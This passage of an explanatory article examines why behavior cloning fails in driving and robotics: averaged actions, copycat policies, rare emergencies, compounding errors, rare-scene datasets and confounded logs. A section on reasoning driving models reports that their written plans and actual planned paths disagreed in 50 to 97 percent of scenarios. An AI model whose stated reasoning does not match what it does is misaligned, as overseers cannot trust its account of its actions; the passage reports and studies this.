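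That is hard to reconcile with the common practice of simulating novices by adding occasional random noise to expert behavior. The evidence that the sidetracks cluster is more modest. About 55 percent fell near a change of subtask, but an even spread would have put roughly 40 percent there, because the windows counted as near a change covered 40 percent of the timeline. About 73 percent of the lining-up movements began and ended within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup, but the annotators' definition already required such a movement to bring the arm closer to its target. Not every sidetrack was an error, since lining up the arm probably helped people succeed. Fang and colleagues studied a single task and did not measure how often most people went wrong at the same point, which determines whether a vote helps.

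### Averaging two safe actions into an unsafe one

A vote at least returns an action that somebody took. Some training methods do not. A steering angle is a number, and a simple way to clone it is to have the model output one number c and to penalize the squared difference from the angle a that the driver chose. The average penalty splits into two parts:

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] − c)²

Only the second part depends on c, and it is zero when c equals the drivers' average. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, and half the drivers pass 1.5 meters to its left and half 1.5 meters to its right. The average is straight ahead. Steering straight has a penalty of 2.25, while passing on the left has a penalty of 4.5, so training moves the policy toward the obstacle. If 70 percent of drivers go left, the best output is 0.6 meters to the left, well short of the 1.5 meters the drivers allowed. A greedy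 policy with separate probabilities for left and right would pass safely in either case.

More data of the same kind would only locate the average more precisely. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the remaining penalty into variation within each strategy and variation between strategies. In the obstacle example, the whole penalty comes from variation between strategies. Nor does it help to give the model a random number so that it will sometimes go left and sometimes right, because *ESP* (2026) shows that any variation in the output with that number increases the squared error. Penalizing the absolute difference instead moves the best output from the mean to the median. That solves the 70 to 30 case, where the median driver goes left, but with an even split every output between the two paths scores equally well.

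Newer policies avoid the problem by representing several actions at once. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so different runs can produce different strategies. An energy-based policy scores candidate actions and searches for a good one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a robot task with a 1-millimeter tolerance in which an energy-based policy succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for squared-error regression.

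The benefit has been smaller on the road. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), a car drifted toward a side road it should have ignored 89 percent of the time with ordinary regression and 44 percent with the energy-based model, though each figure rests on only nine passes. Overall driving did not improve, apparently because few places on the route had a real choice of direction. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could represent both a left and a right turn but drove inconsistently on complex city streets when it had no set route.

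Researchers have also begun to doubt that regression's averaging of distinct strategies explains most of the gap between it and newer generative policies. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 28 robot benchmarks and rejected several popular explanations. If the newer policies succeeded by keeping distinct strategies apart, averaging their sampled actions should make them perform much worse. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) report that this averaging left performance largely unchanged, including in larger pretrained models.

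Zhou and colleagues blame a few demonstrations that the model predicts very badly, which dominate training under squared error. They replaced squared error with a loss that gives such demonstrations less influence, but still had the policy output a single action. On one set of nine simulated tasks, the best success rates were 81.7 percent for squared error, 93.8 percent for diffusion and 95.3 percent for the new loss. Averaging was evidently a minor problem in these tasks, though the obstacle example still holds wherever people split between two routes.

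The new loss may create a different problem for rare safe actions. It multiplies each example's pull on the policy by (c + 1)/(c + e²), where e is the error relative to the size the model predicts for that situation and c is now an adjustable constant. With c = 1, an example with an error ten times the predicted size pulls about a fifth as hard as one with an error of the predicted size, whereas under squared error it would pull ten times as hard. This is an improvement if the example is a slip of the operator's hand. But if it is the one driver who swerved hard for a good reason, the policy learns less from her, unless the model predicts large errors in that situation. The robot benchmarks measured task success, so they don't show whether this problem occurs.

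### Repeating the last action

The pauses in the ice cream recordings show how a minority action can disappear over time. Suppose that 60 percent of the records from some position show no movement (an invented figure) and that the recorder takes five readings a second. A policy that picks an action at random from those records at each reading would still be paused after one second only 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). A greedy policy that sees only the current position would always pick the most common action, so it would pause forever because its position would never change.

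Giving the policy a memory of recent moments should help, because it could tell how long it has been waiting. But memory also lets the policy score well by repeating its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. If the recording yields 600 predictions, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the driver releases the brake. It is 99.8 percent accurate, but it would never start moving. A policy that watched the light but misjudged it 2 percent of the time would score worse in training but be far more useful.

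*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun and colleagues encountered this effect in 2005 and avoided it by giving their steering network a single image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) treats the effect as a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Its example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the light can use it to predict braking almost perfectly. When the model is driving, however, the light stays off until the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light has nothing to prompt it to brake.

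Researchers tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several video games and simple control tasks. A comparison policy received random noise in place of that action or, in the games, the unaltered images. Both policies predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. The policy given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policy, or never did. In Pong, it had a lower prediction error but also a lower score.

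The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a driving simulator built on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy with a record of the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when the policies drove, the one with the record covered less distance (145 units against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. Someone choosing between the two by how well they predicted recorded driving would have chosen the worse driver.

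*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this failure that needs no memory of earlier images. The policy received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next instant, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, a fault named the *inertia problem*. The policy could not have learned this from a demonstrator's bad habit, because the demonstrator was a computer program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian and drove by the rules.

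More data made it worse. The results below come from empty streets in a town and weather absent from training.

| | 10 hours of data | 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91% | 55% |
| Ran out of time | 4% | 42% |
| Hit something | 5% | 3% |
| Traffic lights crossed on red | 64% | 78% |

As the last row shows, the policy trained on 100 hours stood still more often but also ran more red lights, so it had not simply become more law-abiding. In the training town, where timeouts stayed near 2 percent, the extra data did reduce red-light crossings, from 47 to 27 percent. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the unnecessary stopping by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in the unfamiliar town from 66 to 90 percent when it was empty, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic.

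Continuing to drive can be a more harmful error than standing still. In regular traffic in the unfamiliar town, the policy trained on more data timed out on 28 percent of trips, compared with 6 percent for the policy trained on less, but its collisions were lower, at 29 percent instead of 37. *CausalVAD* (2026) examines a vehicle cutting in from the next lane. Driving data mostly show cars continuing straight along straight lanes, so a planner can learn to predict this and miss the car moving across.

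Wen and colleagues measured the copying in six simulated bodies, including a walking figure and a running "cheetah." They hid all velocities, so a policy had to compare two successive moments to infer how the body was moving. They then tested how well each policy's next action could be predicted from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy was more predictable than its expert. The walker fell because one knee kept repeating its last movement, and some cheetahs never left their starting position. Training the network to discard information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one raised the walker's average score from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. Removing the memory instead would usually have made performance worse, because in five of the six tasks the original cloned policy outscored one that saw only a single moment.

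Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the shortcut persists in much larger models. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes sluggish decisions in current driving systems to their reliance on the car's own speed and motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites evidence that a planner can get competitive scores using only that information and a navigation command, with no view of the road. It describes the problem as unsolved, including for systems that add a language model to interpret the scene.

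Researchers disagree about whether more data would solve the problem. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm in a humanlike way, so they could generate unlimited new demonstrations. Policies with a memory predicted the demonstrations better than policies without one but performed worse. Overfitting cannot be the reason, since no demonstration had to be used twice. Park and Levine leave open two explanations, that the policy copies its previous action or that a longer input gives it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. They also found that a larger dataset can slightly reduce performance even when both datasets come from the same source. Codevilla and colleagues had suspected that bias in their driving data caused the decline they saw, but this result suggests that bias may not fully explain it.

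*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports opposing evidence from close to 200 robot policies trained with memories of different lengths. One common network design often failed badly when given a long memory. Another lost some performance when demonstrations were scarce, but the loss shrank or disappeared as the researchers added more. With 100 demonstrations and a memory of 92 time steps, this second design learned to scoop marshmallows exactly twice and then press a button, which requires remembering the first scoop. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network design partly caused failures that earlier researchers had attributed to memory. Since Park and Levine used different networks and tasks, both results could be right.

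Part of the improvement since 2020 probably comes from having policies predict a run of future actions at once. In the red-light example, repeating the last action is wrong for one prediction in 600 when the policy predicts a single step. When it predicts 50 steps, about 50 of the 600 predictions include the moment the car moves off, so training penalizes copying much more. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot that had to enter a password from memory. A policy trained on 10-step runs and one trained on 50-step runs could both track how many buttons the expert had pressed. When the robot acted for itself, tracking errors grew 7.2-fold for the 10-step policy and 2.9-fold for the 50-step policy.

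Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by training the network to report how many buttons had been pressed. The network became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the robot's success rate at entering the password fell from 56 to 19 percent. They attribute this to the fact that near-expert operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few of the histories that a robot creates after it makes one.

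## Emergencies that the data barely contain

The button-pressing robot failed partly because its teachers made too few mistakes for it to learn from. Driving records have a similar gap, with thousands of hours of lane keeping but very little of what drivers do when a child runs into the road. The usual training loss makes this gap easy to overlook.

### How a good average can hide a bad response

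The cloning loss, as Parekh and colleagues showed, is a sum over behaviors such as cruising and emergency braking. Let ρᵢ be the share of the records that show behavior i, and let Kᵢ be the average KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrator in that behavior's states. Leaving out the entropy, which the policy cannot change, the loss is

L = ρ₁K₁ + ρ₂K₂ + … + ρₖKₖ

Since no term can be negative, none can exceed the whole sum. Therefore ρᵢKᵢ ≤ L, and dividing by the share gives

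Kᵢ ≤ L/ρᵢ

The error on a behavior reaches this limit when the policy makes all of its errors on that behavior.

Suppose emergencies make up 0.03 percent of the records, so ρ = 0.0003, and the average loss L is 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The loss on emergencies can then be as high as L/ρ, or about 3.3 nats. If people always take the same safe action in an emergency, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives that action, so the probability could be as low as e^(−3.3), which is under 4 percent. If the loss were 0.001 in every state, the safe action would have a probability of 99.9 percent.

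| Share of the records | Largest possible error (nats) | Lowest probability of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.03% | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.005% |

The running child makes up almost exactly this share of the crossing table, with 3 of its 10,203 records. Engineers would have trouble noticing the problem because the loss they see also includes the entropy of the drivers' choices, which is 0.362 for that table. If the probability of braking for the child fell from 100 percent to under 4 percent, the total loss would rise only to 0.363.

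The bound gives the worst case, and a real policy may do much better. A large network can often memorize three examples, and its training loss on the running child will then be close to zero. Even then, if a test set of 10,000 records includes three emergencies, the policy can respond badly to all three and still have an excellent average.

Rare states also appear in few training steps. If each step uses 256 records drawn at random, about 93 percent of steps will include no emergency. In those steps, training still adjusts parameters that affect emergency braking, but without any examples of it.

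Parekh and colleagues solve one simple case exactly. The policy multiplies the state by a single number θ to get an action, and each behavior has its own ideal value θᵢ. If the states are equally large on average in every behavior, cloning learns the weighted average, Σ ρᵢθᵢ. With a θ of 0 for cruising and 1 for emergency braking, the learned value would be 0.0003, or practically no braking. This is the extreme case of behaviors sharing parameters, since real networks have millions of parameters and can keep behaviors apart far better.

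### A robot arm with unequal practice

The same researchers tested the effect on a simulated robot arm. A trained expert program supplied the demonstrations, so human habits played no part. In one task, the arm picked up a block that started on the left, in the middle or on the right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position. They then cut one position to 9 and raised the other two to 27, which kept the total at 63. In a second task, the arm opened a drawer if a light was on and moved a slider if it was off. The datasets for this task had either 15 demonstrations of each action or 10 of one and 20 of the other.

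The study trained a policy ten times on each dataset and measured its success over 100 attempts. Success on the underrepresented behavior fell significantly in all five cases. The reported test statistics imply drops of roughly one to three times the normal variation between training runs, with the largest drop for the drawer.

Cutting 21 demonstrations to 9 reduces both the behavior's share and the number of examples, and either could have caused the drop. In a further test that partly separates the two, the researchers repeated the scarce demonstrations until every behavior had the same share, and success mostly matched that of policies trained on the balanced data. The share therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of distinct examples. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often obstructed the arm. Success there was lower, probably because the policy overfitted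 to its few demonstrations. Emergencies are more like this case than the others, since they are difficult and rarely happen the same way twice.

The imbalance was mild. Nine demonstrations out of 63 is 14 percent, nearly 500 times the 0.03 percent calculated above. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but gives little idea of how large it would be in real emergencies.

### Events missing from the record

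A dataset may also contain no example at all. If an event happens on average once every m miles, independently of when it last happened, the chance that a log of M miles misses it is

P(no example) = e^(−M/m)

If an event occurs on average once per million miles, there is about a 61 percent chance that a 500,000-mile log contains no examples of it. With three million miles, that chance falls to 5 percent. Collecting at least ten examples with 95 percent confidence would take nearly 16 million miles.

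A driving log can contain many emergencies and still miss most kinds of emergency. If there are 100 kinds and each happens on average once per million miles, a 500,000-mile log would contain about 50 emergencies on average, but no example of about 61 of the kinds. Someone who counted the emergencies without sorting them by kind could easily conclude that the log had good *coverage*, meaning that it represents both the states the system will encounter and the safe responses to them.

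The formula is probably optimistic, because real dangers cluster. Black ice forms in cold weather, and children run into the road near schools at certain hours. A log recorded in one warm city will miss black ice no matter how long it is.

When a state is missing from the data, its share ρ is zero and L/ρ has no finite value. A policy could then have a perfect training loss and still respond to that state in any way. The missing state might be a person lying on the road or, for a chatbot, a crisis that no training conversation covers.

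### Good drivers leave gaps

Recoveries from mistakes are especially rare in data from skilled demonstrators. A good driver seldom drifts toward the edge of the road, so the recordings seldom show how to steer back. A less skilled driver would provide more examples of recovery, but also more mistakes.

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with this around 1990 while developing ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and had five units between the image and its 30 steering directions. It learned in about five minutes from a person driving at around 4 mph.

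Pomerleau identified two weaknesses in this training. Because the person stayed in the middle of the road, the network would get no examples of correcting a drift. And if the training ended on a long straight stretch, the network would lose what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead.

To teach recovery, Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, the software calculated the steering direction that would take the van to the point the driver had been steering toward. If that point were 20 meters ahead (an invented distance) and the image showed the van a meter too far left, the van would have to head about 3 degrees further right to reach it.

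The software also kept a store of 200 training images. Each new set of 15 images replaced stored ones with similar steering directions, so a long stretch of straight road could not displace all the images of curves. With these changes, ALVINN learned to drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed.

No driver had performed the recoveries in the shifted images. Pomerleau could add them because geometry determines the right response to being a meter too far left. The method helps much less when a child runs into the road, because shifting a picture of an empty road doesn't put a child in it, and geometry alone doesn't determine whether to brake or swerve.

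ALVINN also had trouble with rare events. The network saw few or no passing cars in a typical four-minute training run, and it could steer erratically when one appeared later. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes modeling how rare scenes look and adding them to the training set. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 mph. However, someone had to anticipate the passing cars before adding them to the training set.

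A state can also be unfamiliar to a model without looking dangerous to a person. ALVINN learned to follow a poorly marked dirt road that had a ditch on its right, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from side to side. The network had steered mostly by the ditch and had learned only weakly what the road itself looked like.

Selecting recordings for good driving, as Tesla's reviewers did, may leave even fewer examples of recovery in the data. A clip of a driver who drifts and corrects smoothly looks worse than a clip of one who never drifts, but only the first shows how to recover from a drift.

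### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy's excess cost over the expert's can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. If a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε in the states the expert visits, then its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

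The reasoning is fairly simple. Until its first error, the policy is in the expert's states, where its error rate is known. Afterwards it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. If an error is equally likely at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ T²ε/2

Since ε is an average, though, all the errors could fall on the first step. That step would then go wrong with probability Tε and ruin all T steps, so the expected loss would be T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the policy could lose up to 100 steps on average. If each error ruined only its own step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps.

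*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from its previous output. During training, the model always received the correct previous output and erred 1 percent of the time. When it runs on its own output, one mistake leaves it wrong until a second mistake happens to correct it, so by the paper's formula it would make about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

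Ross and colleagues also show when errors stay manageable. If an expert who took over just after any error could limit the total extra loss to u, then the policy's extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, which ordinary cloning never measures. The policy also has to learn how to recover, for example from an expert who labels the states it has wandered into.

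A simple model shows why recovery matters. If a policy leaves familiar states with probability ε at each step and returns with probability r, then over a long drive it spends a share ε/(ε + r) of its time in unfamiliar states.

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of returning per step | Time in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 5% |

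If a driving policy recovers poorly after leaving the situations its training data cover, teaching it to recover helps much more than halving how often it leaves them. Collecting more data on ordinary driving mainly reduces how often it leaves them.

Because of these errors, a system may also need emergency skills more often than the people in its data did. If attentive drivers meet a sudden obstacle at close range in 0.03 percent of their records, a system that reacts later will do so more often, because some situations the drivers resolved early will become emergencies.

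How badly errors compound depends on the kind of task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when actions come from a fixed list, where changing the loss function alone may remove the dependence on task length. Steering and robot movement are continuous, and the paper cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot keep errors from growing exponentially in continuous tasks.

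*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a policy that sees only the current state can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps. If the policy instead accurately predicts k actions at a time, the error grows at most on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, the first factor is about a million, while the second is 121 when k = 10.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation for this improvement, which is that a robot that carries out several actions before looking again makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. The chunking proof suggests another reason, because a policy that chooses one action at a time from an older observation gets the same reduction in error. Both methods slow the reaction to anything new. At ten steps a second, a car that commits to ten actions can't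 respond for one second, during which it travels about 13 meters at 30 mph.

More demonstrations may not remove the dependence on task length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured this dependence in simulated walkers trained to imitate an expert. Behavior cloning got much worse on longer tasks, while a method that asked the expert about states the learner had reached got only somewhat worse. Earlier experiments on similar tasks found little dependence when the learner was capable of matching the expert exactly. The paper therefore suggests that the main cause may be the learner's inability to match the expert, rather than a shortage of examples.

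### Rare scenes in six million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually direct measurement of how rare difficult driving is. The researchers work at Waymo, which operates robotaxis, and they searched a recent set of its driving logs for rare situations.

| Stage | Miles | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| All driving searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by automatic mining | 6,888 | 0.11% |
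| Kept after human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

The automatic stage combined written rules with searches by Google's Gemini model. The rules drew on computer-generated labels for the objects, lanes and predicted movements in each scene. They covered events such as cyclists losing control, pedestrians crossing in poor visibility, animals or furniture on the road, and drivers cutting in aggressively. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of what the search found.

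The figure of 0.03 percent, or about one mile in 3,100, depends heavily on these choices. The reviewers checked only what the search returned, and its rules could find only the kinds of event that their writers anticipated, so nobody knows how many rare scenes it missed. However, many of the categories cover situations that are awkward but not dangerous, such as a detour around roadworks or overtaking on a narrow street, so the share of true emergencies is probably lower. Waymo also drew its clips from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so the figure does not describe human driving alone.

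The published dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, or 22.3 hours in total. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same total in a comparison of datasets, but Xu and colleagues give it as about 12 hours. Most of the clips still show a car going straight, although this now includes hard braking and emergency swerves. Turns at intersections make up about 30 percent and lane changes 10.3 percent.

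### Scoring the response to a rare event

Researchers commonly score a driving model by the average distance between its planned path and the path the car took. This measure has the same weakness as squared error in the obstacle example. If the car passed the obstacle on the left, a plan to hit it scores better than a plan to pass safely on the right.

Waymo's alternative, the *Rater Feedback Score*, compares the plan with three paths that people have rated. For each clip, a reviewer finds the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A motion model then generates up to 64 possible paths, and software reduces these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

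A plan gets a path's full rating if it stays close enough to that path. For a car moving at 11 meters per second or faster, "close enough" means within 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 meters after five. The limits shrink to half these values at very low speeds. Outside them, the credit is

rating × 0.1^(x − 1)

where x is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its limit. The score uses the path that gives the most credit, averages the three-second and five-second results, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

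For example, a plan that is 1.5 meters to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds, but within the limits after five, gets 3.2 points for the first check and 10 for the second. Its score is the average, 6.6, unless another path gives it more.

Unlike a recording, the ratings include judgments about actions the car did not take, but they are only a rough measure of harm. Under the published deductions, a path with a single safety problem keeps 8 points, the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes poor progress. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. A plan that differs harmlessly from all three paths also gets the same minimum score of 4 as one that drives into a pedestrian.

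Across 19 entries in Waymo's public competition, the new rater score correlated only mildly with distance from the recorded path. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors, at 2.8 meters, but a lower rater score than most of its rivals. HMVLM had a larger distance error than many other entries but one of the highest rater scores. Choosing between the two by how closely they reproduced the recorded path would have favored WayNet.

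Two other entries suggest that the choice of measure also matters in training. Both used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Poutine, trained to raise the rater score, scored 7.986 on it, while AutoVLA, trained with a reward based on distance from the recorded path, scored 7.556. The two also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about each scene, and a model trained on a score should do well on it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

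Adding rare scenes to the training data helped a little. In an internal Waymo test, further training on the dataset's own clips raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. The dataset has just 2,037 training clips across 11 categories, so the small gain is not surprising and doesn't show what a much larger collection could do.

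All these scores come from *open-loop* testing, which compares a model's predictions with a fixed recording. In *closed-loop* testing, the model controls the car, and its actions affect what it faces next. Waymo chose open-loop testing because simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too much computing power. A high rater score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover from its own errors.

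### Newer datasets and older ones

Older driving datasets mostly record routine driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90 percent of the maneuvers in nuScenes, one of the most widely used datasets. *TaCarla* (Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of nuPlan, where much of the roughly 1,200 hours of driving is simply moving forward.

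Several newer datasets concentrate on difficult scenes.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds | Waymo's logs | Rules and AI search, then human review |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios | Real driving over two years | Curated for closures, accidents, bad weather and similar |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | Motional's logs in several American cities | AI difficulty rating, then human review |
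| TaCarla | 2.85 million frames, about 79 hours | The CARLA simulator | Scripted scenarios of 36 kinds |

Waymo and nuReasoning define a rare scene differently. For nuReasoning, Huang and colleagues counted a scene only if something unusual in it changed the car's behavior, so a strange vehicle parked harmlessly at the roadside did not qualify. A Gemini model rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts confirmed 82 percent of those rated 5 or higher. Waymo's reviewers kept 30 percent of their candidates, but the two rates do not show which search was better, because both the searches and the review standards differed.

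The same dataset labels alternatives to the recorded action as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. These labels are judgments rather than observed outcomes, and they can be difficult to make. An AI model drafted them, and human experts agreed with it 76 percent of the time before making corrections.

Current models do only moderately well on such scenes. Wagner and colleagues tested seven models on KITScenes LongTail without training them on it. The score compares each model's plan with reference paths for several possible maneuvers, including crashes. Most models averaged between 3, the level assigned to ignoring an instruction, and 5, the level assigned to driving at the wrong speed. The best, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06.

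In a separate simulator test, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop driving performance. Distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative because a smaller distance is better. The score therefore accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in driving performance and distance for about 20 percent, so neither is a good substitute for closed-loop testing.

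Models that write out their reasoning before acting generally did better, except AutoVLA, which scored 3.13, below two of the three models that did not reason in words. Even the better ones often failed to do what they had written. In one example, a model correctly wrote that its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer left, then planned to continue straight at the same speed. Across the ten reasoning models tested, including general-purpose ones, the written and planned actions disagreed in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios. When they disagreed, the written action was usually better.

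This may be because text about road closures is plentiful but recorded paths around them are scarce, so a model can learn to describe a response from few examples of it being carried out. Wagner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that corrupting the written reasoning changed the planned path only slightly, so the two seem to be loosely connected, whatever the cause.

In simulation, engineers can stage as many rare events as they like instead of waiting for them to happen. TaCarla contains 452 scenes in which something suddenly crosses the road, compared with 26 in Bench2Drive, an earlier dataset from the same simulator. But although TaCarla is larger, it has only 43 blocked intersections, compared with Bench2Drive's 582. Going straight is still overrepresented in both datasets, because a car spends most of its time between incidents even on a route full of staged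 ones.

Gorgülü and colleagues also offer a rarity score, which is high when the words in a scene's description seldom appear elsewhere in the dataset. This would help find unusual scenes, but it is another measure of frequency. A parade would score high whether or not it was dangerous, and a common hazard would score low.

Even when a dataset includes the right emergency, it can leave out the reason for the response. PDM-Lite, another dataset from the same simulator, has 84 scenes in which a car must give way to an emergency vehicle. According to Gorgülü and colleagues, its sensors cannot detect one approaching from behind. A policy cloned from those scenes would be trained on examples in which the car makes way for no apparent reason.

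## Records that misstate what was done and how safe it was

The simulated cars that gave way had a good reason, an emergency vehicle behind them, but their sensors missed it. Logs can also be wrong about how dangerous a situation was, what people usually did in it and how well their actions turned out.

| Distortion | What enters the log | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasons | The action and part of the state | Whatever else the person was acting on |
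| Protective treatment | The good outcome | What would have happened without the treatment |
| Selective recording | Moments that trigger the recorder, and people who agree to carry one | Other moments and other people |
| Volunteered feedback | Quick ratings from some users | The silent users and the later consequences |

### Reasons the log leaves out

In the earlier example, a driver hears children behind a parked van, but her car logs only video. If she slows down for them on 100 of 1,000 passes, all 1,000 videos show the same empty street. A policy cloned from these records would match her frequency by slowing down at random 10 percent of the time, but it would hold its speed on about 90 of the 100 passes with children. If it always chose the most likely action, it would never slow down.

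*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies a similar gap in drone recordings of highways. The drone captures the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also watch. In a simplified version, the recorded traffic and the tail light each take one of two values, independently and with equal probability. The driver takes one action when the two values match and the other when they differ, and always earns a reward of 1. In the drone's data, her actions split evenly in either traffic condition. A policy that copies this split exactly therefore chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, and no policy based only on the traffic can do better.

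They prove that cloning is valid when the policy's inputs include everything the expert acted on and no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Some unrecorded reasons are harmless. If a song on the radio affects which of two equally good lanes a driver picks, a clone that picks each lane as often as she does will do as well as she does.

Recording more can make imitation worse. In another highway test, the researchers added the braking of a car in the left lane, which depended on both the tail light and the weather. A policy that ignored this car reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018, while one that used it had a distance of 0.2937. The neighboring car may brake because of the tail light or the weather, so among the records where it brakes, a driver who saw no tail light is more likely to be in bad weather. This links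 the human drivers' actions to the weather in a way that a clone, which sees only the braking, cannot copy.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also covers disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. Its method uses earlier parts of each recording to separate the expert's intended response from the disturbance, and it outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. The method relies on assumptions about how the hidden factors behave over time, which cannot be confirmed from a log alone.

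### Treatment that makes danger look mild

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

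Suppose pneumonia kills 20 percent of asthma patients who go untreated, 5 percent of those treated in intensive care and 10 percent of other patients. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5 percent, half that of other patients. A hospital that relied on this figure and sent 1,000 asthma patients home untreated would have about 200 deaths instead of 50.

The error comes from the logging policy, written μ(a|s), which here is the doctors' way of choosing treatment a for a patient in state s. A model that predicts deaths from the patient's state learns

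P(death | s) = Σ μ(a|s) × P(death | s,a), summed over treatments.

This mixes the danger of the illness with the doctors' response to it, but the decision to send someone home depends only on the risk at home. In the example, asthma looks safer than average when more than two thirds of asthma patients receive intensive care, because at exactly two thirds their rate equals the average (⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 20 = 10).

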